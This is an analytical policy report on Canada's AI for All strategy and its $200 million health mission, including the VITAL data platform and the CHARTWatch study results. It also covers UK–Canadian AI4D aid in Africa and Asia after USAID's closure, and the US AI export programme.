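The 2017 strategy paid for researchers and three AI centres, now the institutes Amii, Mila and Vector. AI for All mainly aims to get people to use AI. The government reasons that people adopt a technology only if they trust it, and that Canada benefits fully only if it controls enough of the computers, data and companies involved. In the year to mid-2025, 12% of Canadian businesses used AI to produce goods or services. The government wants 60% to do so by 2034.

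The federal government still supports researchers and will increase the number of AI chairs it funds from 130 to nearly 200. But the institutes will also receive $130 million to turn research into companies (all sums here are in Canadian dollars).

The missions are partly meant to raise AI adoption. Statistics Canada found that 78% of businesses that don't use AI saw no benefit in it for what they sell, and the Government of Canada hopes that shared projects on hard problems will change their minds. This aim can conflict with helping patients. If changing shifts were the cheapest way for a hospital to shorten its queues, doing so would help patients but wouldn't raise AI adoption.

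### The health mission's share of the money

The AI Missions Program starts with $200 million for health. The government wants to improve access to primary care, cut emergency waits, prevent avoidable visits and reduce doctors' paperwork. It says missions need "clear, measurable targets", but the strategy sets none for the health mission and doesn't say how many years the money will last. Later missions will cover other priority sectors, but the government has not yet set their order or targets.

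Canada has a little over 40 million people, so the mission costs just under $5 per person. That is enough to develop and test a good number of tools but not to hire many doctors.

| Measure | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|
| First AI mission | $200 million | Health projects, not yet chosen |
| Health Sector Data Space | $100 million | Linked, standardised health data |
| VITAL | $100 million | Extension of a hospital data platform |
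| LIFT | $500 million | Financing for small firms that adopt AI |
| Regional AI initiative | $500 million | Adoption and commercialisation across the country |
| Compute Access Fund | $700 million more | Affordable computing for small firms |
| Canadian Tech Growth Fund | $500 million | Growth capital, sometimes in exchange for shares |
| Existing compute investments | Over $2 billion | Canadian computing capacity |

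In *Canada's AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details*, Riehl (2026) gives a total that roughly matches the strategy's new commitments, excluding both LIFT and the existing compute money. The three health items make up about 17% of that total. Health's final share could be higher because health companies can also apply for the general business programmes.

The $2 billion for compute predates the strategy and comes from the 2024 and 2025 budgets, according to Government of Canada's *Canada launches national initiative to build large-scale AI supercomputing capacity* (2026). The government invited applications to build a large public AI supercomputer in April, two months before the strategy. LIFT offers financing through a state-owned bank rather than grants, so a clinic that borrows $100,000 for software has to repay it even if the software is useless.

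### Climate within energy and farming

The five priority sectors are health and life sciences, energy and natural resources, transportation, agriculture, and manufacturing and robotics. Climate is not one of them, so no future mission would obviously cover work such as wildfire forecasting.

In energy, the government wants AI both to speed up the move to clean power and to "optimize extraction". As with the US Genesis Mission's work on underground energy, the same funding line could help cut emissions or produce more oil and gas.

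The agricultural examples are more specific. In one, a Saskatchewan farm uses a digital soil map to divide its land into ten zones, then applies more fertilizer to the productive zones and less to salty patches where it used to be wasted. Nitrogen fertilizer releases nitrous oxide, a powerful greenhouse gas, so better targeting can reduce emissions. But the farmer's stated aim is higher yields, and the strategy doesn't report whether the farm used less fertilizer overall.

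New data centres could also add to Canada's carbon emissions. Companies have proposed 850 megawatts of capacity by 2030, which would use about 7.4 million megawatt-hours a year if it ran constantly. More than 83% of Canada's electricity comes from renewable and other low-emission sources. If the other 17% came from gas plants that emit 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, the data centres would cause about 500,000 tonnes of emissions a year. Emissions would be much higher if the data centres were built in Alberta, which relies heavily on gas, and close to zero if they were built in Quebec, which runs mostly on hydropower.

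### Why the provinces matter

Provinces decide how to pay doctors, how many hospital beds to fund and, often, which software hospitals buy. The federal government contributes money every year and can attach conditions, but it cannot order a hospital in Manitoba to install an AI tool. It has more freedom to fund researchers, data platforms and trials.

All four aims of the health mission depend on provincial decisions. One of the strategy's examples is Jenkins, an open-source program that writes up doctors' notes. Hundreds of emergency doctors in Alberta use it, and the government reports that they see up to 20% more patients per shift. If a doctor sees 24 patients instead of 20, and one of the extra four needs a bed on a full ward, that patient will wait in the emergency department until a bed is free, and only the province can pay for more beds.

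A province may also have little reason to continue a successful project. If a federal grant covers a tool's first three years, the province has to pay the licence fee in the fourth. Hospitals in England had the same problem after their grants from the NHS AI Lab ended, but one national government funded both the Lab and the hospitals. In Canada, the federal and provincial governments would have to agree in advance on who pays after the trial, and the strategy describes no such agreement for the mission.

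Incompatible medical records make it harder to use the same AI tool across the country. In 2024 the federal government introduced Bill C-72, which would have required companies that sell medical record software to ensure it could exchange data with other systems. El Sabawy, Feldman and Pinto (2024), in *The Connected Care for Canadians Act*, called the bill an important step but raised concerns about data governance, the timetable and whether doctors would change how they work. This first attempt lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

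The federal government's position is closest to that of the European Commission, which also funds medical AI without running hospitals. But the EU's Health Data Space is based on a binding regulation, while Canada's new data projects need each province's consent.

### VITAL and the Health Sector Data Space

Amol Verma and Fahad Razak, two doctors at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, founded the hospital data platform VITAL with colleagues in other provinces. Its first phase covers 160 hospitals in Ontario, Alberta and Quebec, which serve over 20 million people. According to Unity Health Toronto's *$100-million awarded to health data platform founded by St. Michael’s Hospital physicians* (2026), VITAL will deliver data in near real time for research, clinical trials and AI development.

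Each province keeps authority over its own data, and VITAL connects the data so researchers can analyse it together. In a simplified example, a researcher wants to know how often patients with pneumonia die in hospital. Ontario's system reports 600 deaths among 10,000 patients, and Alberta's reports 150 among 3,000. The researcher can calculate a combined rate of 5.8% without seeing anyone's record. Training an AI model this way is more complicated, but the records can still stay where they are.

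The method works only if the provinces record data in the same way. If Alberta counted patients who died in the emergency department and Ontario did not, the combined rate would be misleading. The Health Sector Data Space should help, because it is meant to link standardised data for trials, research and measuring performance. The government will build it with the Canadian Institute for Health Information (CIHI), which collects national health statistics. CIHI had already signed a three-year partnership with GEMINI, VITAL's predecessor in Ontario, to work towards an integrated hospital data system (CIHI, 2025). The strategy does not explain how the two $100 million projects will divide the work.

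The provinces also have different starting points. Alberta has a single electronic record system for all its hospitals. GEMINI collects data from more than 40 Ontario hospitals, while the Quebec network has used live records from eight hospitals. Another province with several incompatible systems will probably need more money and time than Alberta did.

The new $100 million comes on top of $110 million from federal, provincial and institutional sources. The earlier money includes $30 million from the 2024 federal budget and $24.5 million from the Canada Foundation for Innovation, which funds research facilities (Kervin, 2026, *Canada puts $100M behind national health data network*). Unity Health Toronto's *Healthcare leaders across Canada gather at St. Michael’s for launch of Vital* (2026) gives the combined figure of $210 million, less than half of which comes from AI for All.

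The strategy promises to expand VITAL to five more provinces. If all the new money goes to them, that is $20 million for each. In a later announcement, the Government of Canada said only that the platform "could expand". Six provinces and the Northwest Territories have expressed interest, so the target looks achievable, but any of them could still refuse or set conditions.

GEMINI's record is a reason to expect useful results. It holds data on three million hospital stays over about a decade and has supported more than 150 research projects, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The University of Toronto's *How a project led by Unity Health and U of T researchers* (2026) credits it with saving Ontario tens of millions of dollars and preventing deaths. The university employs both of GEMINI's founders, so an outside evaluation would be more convincing.

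VITAL meets some of the conditions for public-interest AI. Indigenous health organisations will govern their own platform and link it to the hospital data on their terms. This should fill gaps in knowledge about the hospital care of First Nations, Inuit and Métis patients. VITAL's 13-member advisory committee includes a former privacy commissioner and the chair of a patients' network, but it only gives guidance. VITAL also plans partnerships with companies. The public could better judge these if VITAL published who got access, for what purpose and on what financial terms.

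### What the CHARTWatch study found

The strategy's main evidence that AI can save lives in hospital is CHARTWatch, a warning system at St. Michael's Hospital. The government reports that unexpected deaths on one ward fell by 26% after the hospital started using it there. The strategy describes the system under a heading about the emergency room, but researchers tested it on patients already admitted to a general medicine ward.

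CHARTWatch uses about 100 inputs from a patient's record, such as blood tests, heart rate and pain scores, to estimate the risk of death or intensive care, and updates the estimate every hour. It also accounts for how the readings change, so a heart rate that is always high may count for less than one that has just risen. When the risk becomes high, the system pages the doctors and the nurse in charge. It doesn't send another page about the same patient for 48 hours.

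Verma said on the CMAJ Podcast episode *AI versus physicians* that about one in three patients flagged by the system dies or needs intensive care. In an earlier test, for four months, a research assistant asked doctors and nurses every day which patients they expected to get worse. The model was about as accurate as the staff but made different mistakes. The combined predictions identified 16% more of the patients who deteriorated than the staff's predictions alone, without more false alarms.

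The hospital also introduced steps for staff to follow after an alert, and emails that help nurses avoid giving one colleague several high-risk patients. The study therefore measured the combined effect of the software and these changes. A hospital that bought only the software might get less benefit.

Verma, Stukel and colleagues (2024) compared patients admitted between November 2020 and June 2022, when the system was on, with those admitted between November 2016 and June 2020. They gave more weight to the kinds of patients who appeared in both periods, so that a change in the patient mix would not distort the result. Their comparison group was patients on the hospital's heart, lung and kidney wards, where staff received no alerts. The study covered 13,649 admissions to general medicine and 8,470 to the other wards.

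The main outcome was death in hospital among patients who were not receiving palliative care. The researchers also ran the model on old records and on the comparison wards, to find patients who would have triggered an alert:

| Patients | Deaths before | Deaths after | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General medicine, all | 2.1% | 1.6% | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) |
| Comparison wards, all | 2.1% | 1.9% | 0.89 (0.63–1.28) |
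| General medicine, high risk | 10.3% | 7.1% | 0.69 (0.46–1.02) |
| Comparison wards, high risk | 10.6% | 10.4% | 0.98 (0.60–1.59) |

The 26% comes from the ratio of 0.74 in the first row. In absolute terms, there were about five fewer deaths per 1,000 admissions. Based on the interval, the data fit anything from a 45% fall to no change.

Deaths on the comparison wards also fell, by about two per 1,000, although nobody there received an alert, so something else may have lowered deaths across the hospital. Subtracting the comparison wards' fall leaves about three fewer deaths per 1,000 in general medicine. With full adjustment, the estimated extra fall is 21%, but the interval runs from a 50% fall to a 24% rise. The strategy quotes the 26% figure and doesn't mention the comparison wards.

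The results for high-risk patients are the best reason to think CHARTWatch helped. If the alerts saved lives, deaths should fall most among patients who triggered them and change little among similar patients elsewhere. The table shows that pattern, although the numbers are too small to rule out chance.

A comparison ward can account for changes that affect the whole hospital, but not for changes on one ward. If general medicine had hired more experienced nurses in 2021, deaths there might have fallen without CHARTWatch. The pandemic is a particular problem because CHARTWatch was in use only after the pandemic began. The researchers excluded patients with Covid-19 or influenza, but the pandemic also changed staffing and who came to hospital.

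The SGEM (2024), an emergency medicine podcast, notes that different outcomes for seven patients would have made the main result statistically insignificant. It adds that Verma and three co-authors invented CHARTWatch and may acquire shares in Signal1, the company that bought it. The podcast's guest reviewer works at Unity Health, which runs St. Michael's, but wanted a randomised trial at several hospitals before emergency departments rely on the tool.

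A randomised trial supports a different warning system, which uses nurses' notes. NEJM Journal Watch describes the trial, which covered 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions. The death rate was 0.55% in the units that used the system and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. This makes it more plausible that CHARTWatch works, but the two systems use different data and prompt different responses.

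VITAL could make a similar trial of CHARTWatch fairly easy. Researchers would need roughly 23,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 2.1% to 1.6%, and more if they randomised whole wards. GEMINI's hospitals recorded about 300,000 stays a year on average. Most of the cost would come from installing the system and training staff, which the health mission could pay for.

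The same hospital group is already involved in a trial, covering 15,000 patients at 13 hospitals, of an AI tool that predicts delirium, a sudden and severe state of confusion. About a quarter of adults in hospital with medical or surgical problems develop delirium, up to 40% of cases are preventable, and each case adds about $11,000 in costs. If those figures apply to the trial's patients, preventing every avoidable case would save up to $16.5 million. The tool can achieve only part of that saving, because preventing delirium still requires a nurse to help the patient sleep, drink and move around.

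### Progress and responses since June

VITAL is the only one of the three health projects with an established platform and a named team. Nearly 250 people attended its launch at St. Michael's in June. As of late 2026, the government seems not to have published a call for proposals, numerical targets or awards for the $200 million mission. Until it does, a rural clinic can't tell whether it is eligible on its own or would need a university or company as a partner.

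Health groups have mostly welcomed the money. Caroline Lidstone-Jones, who leads the Indigenous Primary Health Care Council, said the Indigenous-governed platform would help close data gaps that have shaped health policy for too long. Her organisation is a partner in VITAL, so its support is not surprising, but it also has direct experience of those gaps.

Others wanted more detail. Santis Health, a health policy consultancy, says in *National AI Strategy* (2026) that the strategy came six months late and contains very little on how the funding or the new rules will work. Global News' *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* reports that opposition Conservatives and independent experts called the strategy "very short on details". Santis Health also expects the preference for Canadian companies to put American and Chinese suppliers at a significant disadvantage.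 Like the EU's "buy European" policy, this preference could keep a better product out of a hospital.

The law firm Torys suggests in *AI for All* (2026) that the government may have chosen health partly to build trust, because people would notice shorter emergency waits. That could work, but a visible failure would reduce trust. Privacy is an obvious risk, and the government has promised a new privacy law but given little detail. Another risk is unclear responsibility for mistakes. Kervin finds the rules for protecting VITAL's data clear, but accountability for the AI tools less clear. If a company trains a warning system on data from three provinces and the system misses a dying patient in a fourth, the family may not know whether to complain to the hospital, the province or the company.

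## Aid for AI in Africa and Asia after the closure of USAID

Canada pays for AI research in poorer countries through Artificial Intelligence for Development (AI4D), a joint programme with the United Kingdom. The programme supports people in Africa and Asia who build AI tools or advise their governments on AI policy. The US aid agency, USAID, worked with AI4D until the Trump administration closed the agency in 2025. The US government now concentrates on helping American companies sell AI abroad.

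### AI4D's money and structure

Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a state-owned body that funds research in developing countries, started AI4D with Sweden's aid agency in 2020. They committed 20 million Canadian dollars over five years. According to IDRC's *Artificial Intelligence for Development*, this first phase funded three university laboratories and three policy research centres, and led to nearly 100 innovations.

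The second phase runs from April 2024 to March 2029 and has a much larger budget of £63.6 million. The UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) provides £53 million of this, or 83%. IDRC provides the rest and manages the grants.

The headline figures for the programme overlap. DevelopmentAid's *UK unites with global partners to accelerate development using AI* reported that the UK announced £80 million of AI funding with Canada, the United States and the Gates Foundation at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The programme's timeline, published by AI4D, puts the British and Canadian partnership at £38 million and adds £20 million in 2024 for an expansion into the Indo-Pacific. Adding all three figures gives £138 million, more than twice what the two governments have budgeted.

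A fourth figure, from the AI summit in India in February 2026, is €58 million for a British AI fund for the Global South, listed in *A Kenya Technology Prosperity Deal Could Help Washington Secure Durable AI Partnerships* (Munga, 2026). The fund is probably AI4D announced again, since AI4D's £38 million and £20 million also add up to 58 million, though in pounds rather than euros.

In Africa, AI4D pays for laboratories, policy hubs and innovation networks. The laboratories train students and do research at public universities. The policy hubs in Senegal, Kenya and South Africa each advise governments across a region. The innovation networks distribute small grants to teams that work on food, health or gender equality.

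A team in Ghana trained a model on 25,344 recordings of mosquito wingbeats to tell species apart, with a 92% success rate. Health workers could use the results to decide where to spray, but nobody has yet measured whether fewer people fall ill. A South African team built air-pollution sensors for about $100 each, installed the first 30 around Johannesburg and planned 120 more. The sensors send readings to the national air-quality system, so officials can use them straight away.

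### What the A+ score measured

In April 2025, FCDO officials gave the second phase an A+ for its first year. FCDO's scale runs from C up to A++. An A means that a programme meets expectations, and an A++ means that it substantially exceeds them. FCDO's *AI for Development* (2025), the official review, breaks the score into six parts:

| Part of the programme | Weight | Score | Example of a result | Target |
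|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with policymakers | 23% | A++ | 27 events | 10 |
| Research on AI policy | 23% | A+ | 19 working and conference papers | 10 |
| Data | 13% | A+ | 6 datasets | 3 |
| Laboratories and training | 23% | A+ | 28 laboratories and networks | 25 |
| New AI tools | 18% | A+ | 57 health innovations | 47 |
| Wider use of proven tools | 0% | None | 1 innovation supported | None |

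The last part is closest to the programme's purpose, but it did not count. Officials had not expected any tool to be ready for wider use in the first year, so they set no target.

The programme added 34 projects that year, 15 of them from the first phase. Officials counted one innovation as successfully scaled, a first-phase service for pregnant women run by the Kenyan organisation Jacaranda Health. The programme reached 1,100 people, all through tools developed in the first phase. Most of these tools were chatbots on sexual and reproductive health. One of them, BESHTE, answers young Kenyans' questions about HIV in English, Swahili and the street slang Sheng, and had about 500 users.

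The figure of 1,100 matches the target exactly, probably by design, because officials used the first year to set baselines for later comparison. The figure did not affect the programme's A+, because FCDO scores activities rather than the changes in people's lives those activities are meant to produce.

Most of the year's £7.5 million of spending went to laboratories and networks that had barely started, so it is unfair to judge it by spending per person, which was about £6,800 for 1,100 people and would be very poor for a chatbot. Ministers attended the launch of the laboratories in Senegal in January 2025, three months before the reporting year ended. A doctoral student who started there that month will probably not finish before 2028. At this stage it is reasonable to count contracts signed, students enrolled and events held, as long as nobody presents the score as evidence that the tools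 work.

The A+ is somewhat generous even as a measure of set-up. Sixty-six policymakers took part in research against a target of 20, which suggests that the target was too low, and officials recommended more realistic targets for later years. The programme's total of 12 African laboratories included two, in Nigeria and Ethiopia, that had not yet opened. In October 2025, the UK government's *UK announces major AI for development initiatives at G20 in South Africa* described a new AI safety laboratory in Cape Town as the 12th, so at least one of the planned laboratories had apparently been dropped from the count or had still not opened.

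Most of the work on new tools was also in health. Officials recorded 57 innovations in health, one in farming, and none in education or climate resilience, although AI4D covers climate. They said that finding the right approach and partners for climate and education had taken longer than expected.

The people who ran the programme for FCDO also led the review, and a manager from the same team checked it. They had no obvious reason to hide poor results, since they published the figure of 1,100, but an outside reviewer might have been less likely to award an A+.

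In May 2026 the development minister at the time, Baroness Chapman, gave a very different account of the results, crediting Jacaranda's chatbot with helping millions of women in Kenya to manage the risks of pregnancy safely (Chapman, 2026, *Baroness Chapman's speech on transforming scientific discovery at the Global Partnerships Conference*). Both numbers could be accurate, because officials counted only people reached through the health network's small projects, while Chapman seems to have counted everyone who can use Jacaranda's service. Judging AI4D's contribution requires knowing how many women the service would have reached without the grant, and whether those who used it had safer pregnancies.

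### The missing evaluations

A review of the second year was due in spring 2026 but does not seem to be public. It would matter more than the first, because it should show whether the new laboratories have produced tools that people use. FCDO plans to judge the policy work by whether countries improve their scores on the Global Index on Responsible AI, which compares national policies and practice. Officials expected a second edition of the index in mid-2026 and a positive result in the programme's 2026–27 review.

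IDRC helped pay for that index, so it is not a fully independent test of IDRC's own programme. A country could also raise its score by passing a law that it does not enforce.

The full evaluation of AI4D's first phase does not seem to be public. IDRC invited bids for a mid-term evaluation in January 2023 (IDRC's *AI4D Africa Mid-Term Evaluation* (2023)), and the consultancy Genesis Analytics evaluated the phase in 2024 to help shape the next one. Judging by FCDO's summary, the consultants praised AI4D as an early investor in African AI and wanted it to link its researchers more closely with governments, companies and the demand for particular skills and tools.

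IDRC responded by giving the laboratories a grant to coordinate their work and having the innovation networks do more research. These changes seem sensible, but the summary omits how many of the first phase's nearly 100 innovations people still use. That number would be better evidence of the value of small grants than any of the first-year scores.

### Who shapes an African AI strategy

AI4D's largest effect so far may be on government policy. According to FCDO, AI4D grantees helped draft the national AI strategies of Senegal, Ghana, Nigeria, Kenya, Uganda and South Africa, and the African Union's continental strategy.

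It is hard to tell how much the grantees influenced the texts. Officials write in one sentence of the review that governments "consulted" the grantees, and in the next that the grantees contributed to the drafting. Contributors could include both someone who spent an afternoon at a consultation and someone who wrote a chapter. AI4D also has a target of 11 policies informed by its evidence, which it met exactly. Such a target gives both grantees and officials a reason to overstate small contributions.

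There is a good argument that this is local leadership. A government with few AI specialists will need outside help, and the alternatives to local academics include foreign consultants and companies that hope to sell it AI. A Ghanaian professor knows which hospitals have reliable electricity and which languages patients speak, and will still be in Ghana when the strategy needs revising. In Cape Town, the researchers' ideas seem to have come before the money. The Global Center on AI Governance, an AI4D partner, reports that its researcher Samuel Segun led a paper on an African agenda for AI safety, and that the grant for the new laboratory followed.

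The donors still make the decisions that most affect a grantee's future. AI4D's highest committee has two members, a senior official from FCDO and one from IDRC, and no African institution has a seat. The donors also choose the themes of calls for proposals. In August 2025 they invited proposals on AI's social and economic effects in Africa and gave African researchers six weeks to respond (IDRC, *Call for concept notes*, 2025). Genesis Analytics, which evaluated the programme's first phase, was also paid to help write AI4D's *Learning Agenda on the socio-economic and political impacts of AI in Africa*, which sets research priorities for the subject.

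A researcher whose laboratory depends on British money might worry about the next grant when advising a ministry on whether to buy from British, American or Chinese firms, even without instructions from FCDO. For security reasons, the Canadian government already bars its research funders from supporting scientists affiliated with certain listed foreign organisations, and IDRC was examining how far this would restrict its grants in Asia.

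Donors gain influence by coordinating. AI4D's funders meet regularly with the Gates Foundation and the German development ministry to agree on priorities. This prevents them from paying for the same dataset twice, and it led the Gates Foundation to join an £8 million joint investment in African languages. But a researcher whose idea does not interest the group may have few other places to apply. FCDO also worries that several donors will together offer more money than the few suitable African institutions can manage.

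The influence is probably modest, because most African governments share the broad aim of "responsible AI". A practical safeguard would be to add African members to the committee and publish what grantees recommended alongside what governments adopted. Advice that sometimes went against British or Canadian interests would be good evidence of independence.

Another risk is that donors leave after governments adopt the strategies. Vota (2026), in *FCDO Promises to Halve the Digital Divide. Where Is the Money?*, warns that African ministries write digital plans that rely on British support and discover the funding gap only when they try to carry them out. Many European strategies also lack a dedicated budget, but European governments can more easily find the money later.

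### The AI Evidence Alliance

In October 2025 the UK announced the AI Evidence Alliance for Social Impact, which is meant to find out which AI tools help people in Africa and Asia. The Alliance has £2.75 million. FCDO provides £1 million of this, which is less than 2% of its budget for AI4D. The Alliance's whole budget is about a quarter of what the British government is paying for EDITH, a trial of AI in breast screening.

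IDRC and Community Jameel, a philanthropic organisation, are the other main funders. The Alliance is run by IDinsight and the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab (J-PAL), which both specialise in evaluation. J-PAL is an MIT-based network of economists who test social programmes with randomised trials. Its wider AI project has $7.5 million, including money from Google's charitable arm, Google.org. In a call for proposals, J-PAL (2025) offered up to $200,000 for a full trial. At that maximum, $7.5 million would pay for 37 trials, before any spending on staff, pilots or training.

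J-PAL's first round supported four randomised trials and four pilots in seven countries. In one study, health workers in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu will use a handheld device and a machine-learning model to identify adults at risk of a silent heart attack, one without obvious symptoms. According to J-PAL's *Leading on AI for Social Good*, the researchers will examine whether more people get a diagnosis and follow up on it. Follow-up matters as much as diagnosis. In England, AI sped up chest X-ray reports but not cancer diagnosis, because patients still had to wait for the next step.

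In Kenya, researchers are studying whether an AI tool helps careers advisers notice skills that jobseekers have overlooked, such as those learned in informal work. They will track how people look for work and whether they find it. If more people find jobs in the group with the tool than in a similar group without it, the tool probably helped. Counting users, as AI4D's review does for chatbots, could not show this.

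Not all eight studies in the first round concern poor countries. One is in France's public employment service, and another, described in MIT News' *New J-PAL research and policy initiative to test and scale AI innovations*, is with Italy's education ministry. J-PAL names Google.org as the supporter of the first round, so British aid did not necessarily pay for these studies, and the first eight are a poor guide to what the Alliance will fund with its own money.

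None of the eight studies seems to have produced results by late 2026, but they received funding only within the past year or so. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), a technical report from Google, already covers a trial of the company's own AI model in mathematics lessons in Sierra Leone. Google deserves credit for testing the model with African pupils, but it has an interest in the result. The Alliance could add a good deal by having independent researchers repeat such trials, preferably without Google.org's money.

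In the meantime, J-PAL launched an AI Evidence Playbook at the India summit to help governments decide which AI programmes are worth trying. The guide draws on earlier trials, including some of older technologies (J-PAL's *March 2026 Global Monthly Newsletter* (2026)). It cannot replace trials of the AI tools themselves, but it is useful because governments are already buying AI.

### Small grants for scientific breakthroughs

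In May 2026 Chapman announced another programme, AI for Development Science Breakthroughs, a joint effort by FCDO and the UK's science ministry. AI4D mostly supports people who apply existing AI methods to local problems, while the new programme will test whether AI can speed up research itself. FCDO's *AI for Development Science Breakthroughs* describes three to five projects with "small, targeted catalytic funding". FCDO has not published the amount, but Chapman called it a "modest investment".

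The programme's priorities are weather prediction, drought- and disease-resistant crops, and new drugs. A small budget will achieve the most in weather prediction. The European forecasting centre ECMWF already gives away its AI model, and Malawi's weather service is testing Norway's, so a grant could pay for local data and staff to adapt a working system. Drug discovery suits a small budget least because someone else would have to pay for the clinical trials, as with the EU's planned challenge.

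FCDO has also changed its general plans for research. It expects to spend up to £1 billion on development research by 2030 and wants to move "from donor to investor", according to its *Global Research and Technology Development approach paper 2026* (2026). It plans to offer more expertise and attract more outside money, and promises that institutions in poorer countries will help to choose priorities and lead research. Five British ministries have agreed to consider the UK's strategic interests as a secondary benefit of such research, as long as its main purpose is development.

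### AI4D's share of a shrinking aid budget

The British government is cutting aid from 0.5% of gross national income to 0.3% by 2027. Bond (2025), a network of British development charities, reported how far FCDO's budget for aid programmes would fall. The table compares it with an equal yearly share of FCDO's £53 million for AI4D, which is £10.6 million:

| Financial year | FCDO programme aid | AI4D's share |
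|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | £9.3 billion | 0.11% |
| 2025–26 | £8.7 billion | 0.12% |
| 2026–27 | £6.8 billion | 0.16% |
| 2027–28 | £6.19 billion | 0.17% |

AI4D therefore gets about 0.16% of FCDO's programme budget in 2026–27. FCDO had paid out only £6.5 million by the first review, less than the table assumes. To use the full budget by March 2029, it would have to spend about £11.6 million a year, which would raise the 2026–27 share to 0.17%. AI4D's share of all British aid is smaller, because FCDO's programme budget excludes aid that other ministries spend.

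AI4D's share is rising only because the total is falling. Its budget looks secure compared with those of other programmes, but FCDO has not published enough detail to confirm this. Vota finds a single line for digital technology in FCDO's plans, worth £24 million in 2026–27 and £70 million over three years. If AI4D is part of that line, it takes up almost half, leaving little for connecting people to the internet. Digital development is also missing from the priorities FCDO published in July 2026, which are humanitarian aid, health, and climate and nature.

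Cuts to other programmes could harm AI4D's work more than a cut to AI4D itself. FCDO's spending through country and regional programmes will fall by 43% between 2024–25 and 2028–29, according to Bond's *New FCDO annual report lays bare devastating cuts to the poorest* (2026), and Africa is among the regions that lose most. A chatbot can tell a pregnant woman that her headache and swollen hands need urgent attention, but she then needs a clinic with a midwife and medicine, which she may not have if the aid that paid for it has stopped.

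FCDO's programme budget will fall by about £3.1 billion between 2024–25 and 2027–28. Cancelling AI4D to fund clinics instead would make up for about 0.3% of that a year. A tool that lets one nurse safely advise twice as many patients could also be worth more when there are fewer nurses. This makes it more urgent to find out which tools do that, and the Alliance has the smallest budget of AI4D's main initiatives whose costs are public.

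### What ended with USAID

USAID was one of AI4D's partners and, judging by their joint work, not a large funder of AI in its own right. In 2024 it supported the release of the first Global Index on Responsible AI, which covered 138 countries. It also gave early-stage grants to AI projects, which AI4D later listed in a shared database with those of the Gates Foundation, IDRC and Germany's development agency. USAID had promised money for a new project to give African researchers computing power. There seems to be no public total for its spending on AI, partly because much of that spending was probably included in health and farming programmes.

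President Trump froze most foreign aid in January 2025, and his administration cancelled most of USAID's programmes within weeks. On 1 July the State Department took over what remained. AI4D lost a partner for its computing project and began working with Canada's foreign ministry on a new proposal. In the April 2025 review, FCDO officials still cited USAID's funding as a sign that AI4D was good value for money, although they noted elsewhere that the agency had been restructured.

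The greater loss was again in the health services that the technology depends on. The United States has long paid for a large part of Kenya's HIV care. BESHTE encourages young Kenyans to take an HIV test, but this helps only if a nearby clinic has test kits and someone to give the results. Other donors have not filled the gap. Global aid fell by 23% in 2025, according to the *Annual report 2025-26* (2026) of ICAI, the UK's aid watchdog.

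### American AI as an export

The Trump administration's main offer to other countries is now the American SI Exports Program. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's name for AI.) In November 2026 the Commerce Department chose 33 groups of companies to take part. Each group had to offer a complete package of hardware, data services, models, security and applications, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026).

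American diplomats will present foreign governments and companies with a menu of the packages. If a customer chooses one, the sellers get help from US officials, faster decisions on export licences, and priority when they seek federal financing. A second phase, which opened on 30 November, lets companies apply for support with a single deal without offering a full package.

The programme's stated purpose is to promote American technology, and nothing in its terms favours poor countries or social uses. Commercial sales do not count as official development assistance, which has to be mainly for a developing country's benefit and on easier terms than the market offers. Faster export licences will probably matter most to buyers of advanced chips for large data centres, and are of little use to a health ministry that wants a messaging service for pregnant women.

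Federal loans could reach more people. In September 2026 the administration lent $99.6 million to an American-owned mobile phone network in Africa, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lends $100M to US-owned cell phone network in Africa* (2026). This is more than FCDO's contribution to AI4D of roughly $70 million. The network has to repay the loan, so it will tend to build where customers can pay. But better coverage would help people use services such as Jacaranda's.

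The programme may also support sales that would have happened without it. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the administration should use the programme as a foreign policy tool instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. If a wealthy Gulf state would buy American chips anyway, speeding up the paperwork adds little to American influence and does not help development.

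By June 2026 the United States had signed technology agreements with the UK, Japan, South Korea and Sweden, but Munga found no structured US AI partnership with any African country and proposed starting with Kenya. Other countries have offered much larger sums than AI4D's. The United Arab Emirates has announced $1 billion for AI in Africa, and China's $50 billion pledge to the continent in 2024 includes some AI projects. It is unclear how much of this money is new or how much will arrive.

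Munga (2026) explains in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* that African developers often prefer open-weight models to a complete package. Anyone can download these models, adapt them and run them on their own computers without paying for each use. The best-known American models run on their makers' servers, and customers pay for access. Developers have published more than 150,000 variants of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, compared with 83,000 variants of Google's models.

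A Ugandan example shows that the supplier's nationality need not matter. The developer of Sunflower, a model for several languages, built it on Qwen but chose Google's open-weight model, Gemma, for newer work. Gemma costs about as much to train, needs less computing to run, fits on a phone, and can handle speech, which helps people who cannot read. Google gained a Ugandan user by releasing a suitable free model, without needing diplomats to promote it.

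### Grants or exports

| | AI4D | American export programme |
|---|---|---|
| What the government provides | Grants to researchers and innovators | Diplomatic help, faster licences, referrals for financing |
| Who chooses the use | Donors set themes; researchers propose projects | The buyer chooses from what companies offer |
| Who pays in the end | British and Canadian taxpayers | The foreign buyer, sometimes with a loan |
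| Main aim | Development | American technological leadership |
| Evidence on social results, late 2026 | First-year counts; trials under way | None yet |

The best argument for exports, as for commercial medical AI in Europe, is that a paying customer gives the supplier a reason to maintain a product after a grant would have ended. Exports also let an African government choose what it needs, while a donor that funds a particular theme may offer a chatbot to a ministry that wanted software for managing medicine stocks. A product with millions of users elsewhere has also usually had more of its faults found and fixed than a student project.

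This argument depends on the buyer having money and a real choice, and many rural clinics have neither. A full package could also make it expensive to change supplier later if the data, models and applications all come from one group of companies. Federal financing can help a government that is short of cash, but if the government borrows for a system that fails, it must still repay the loan and still has the problem the system was meant to solve.

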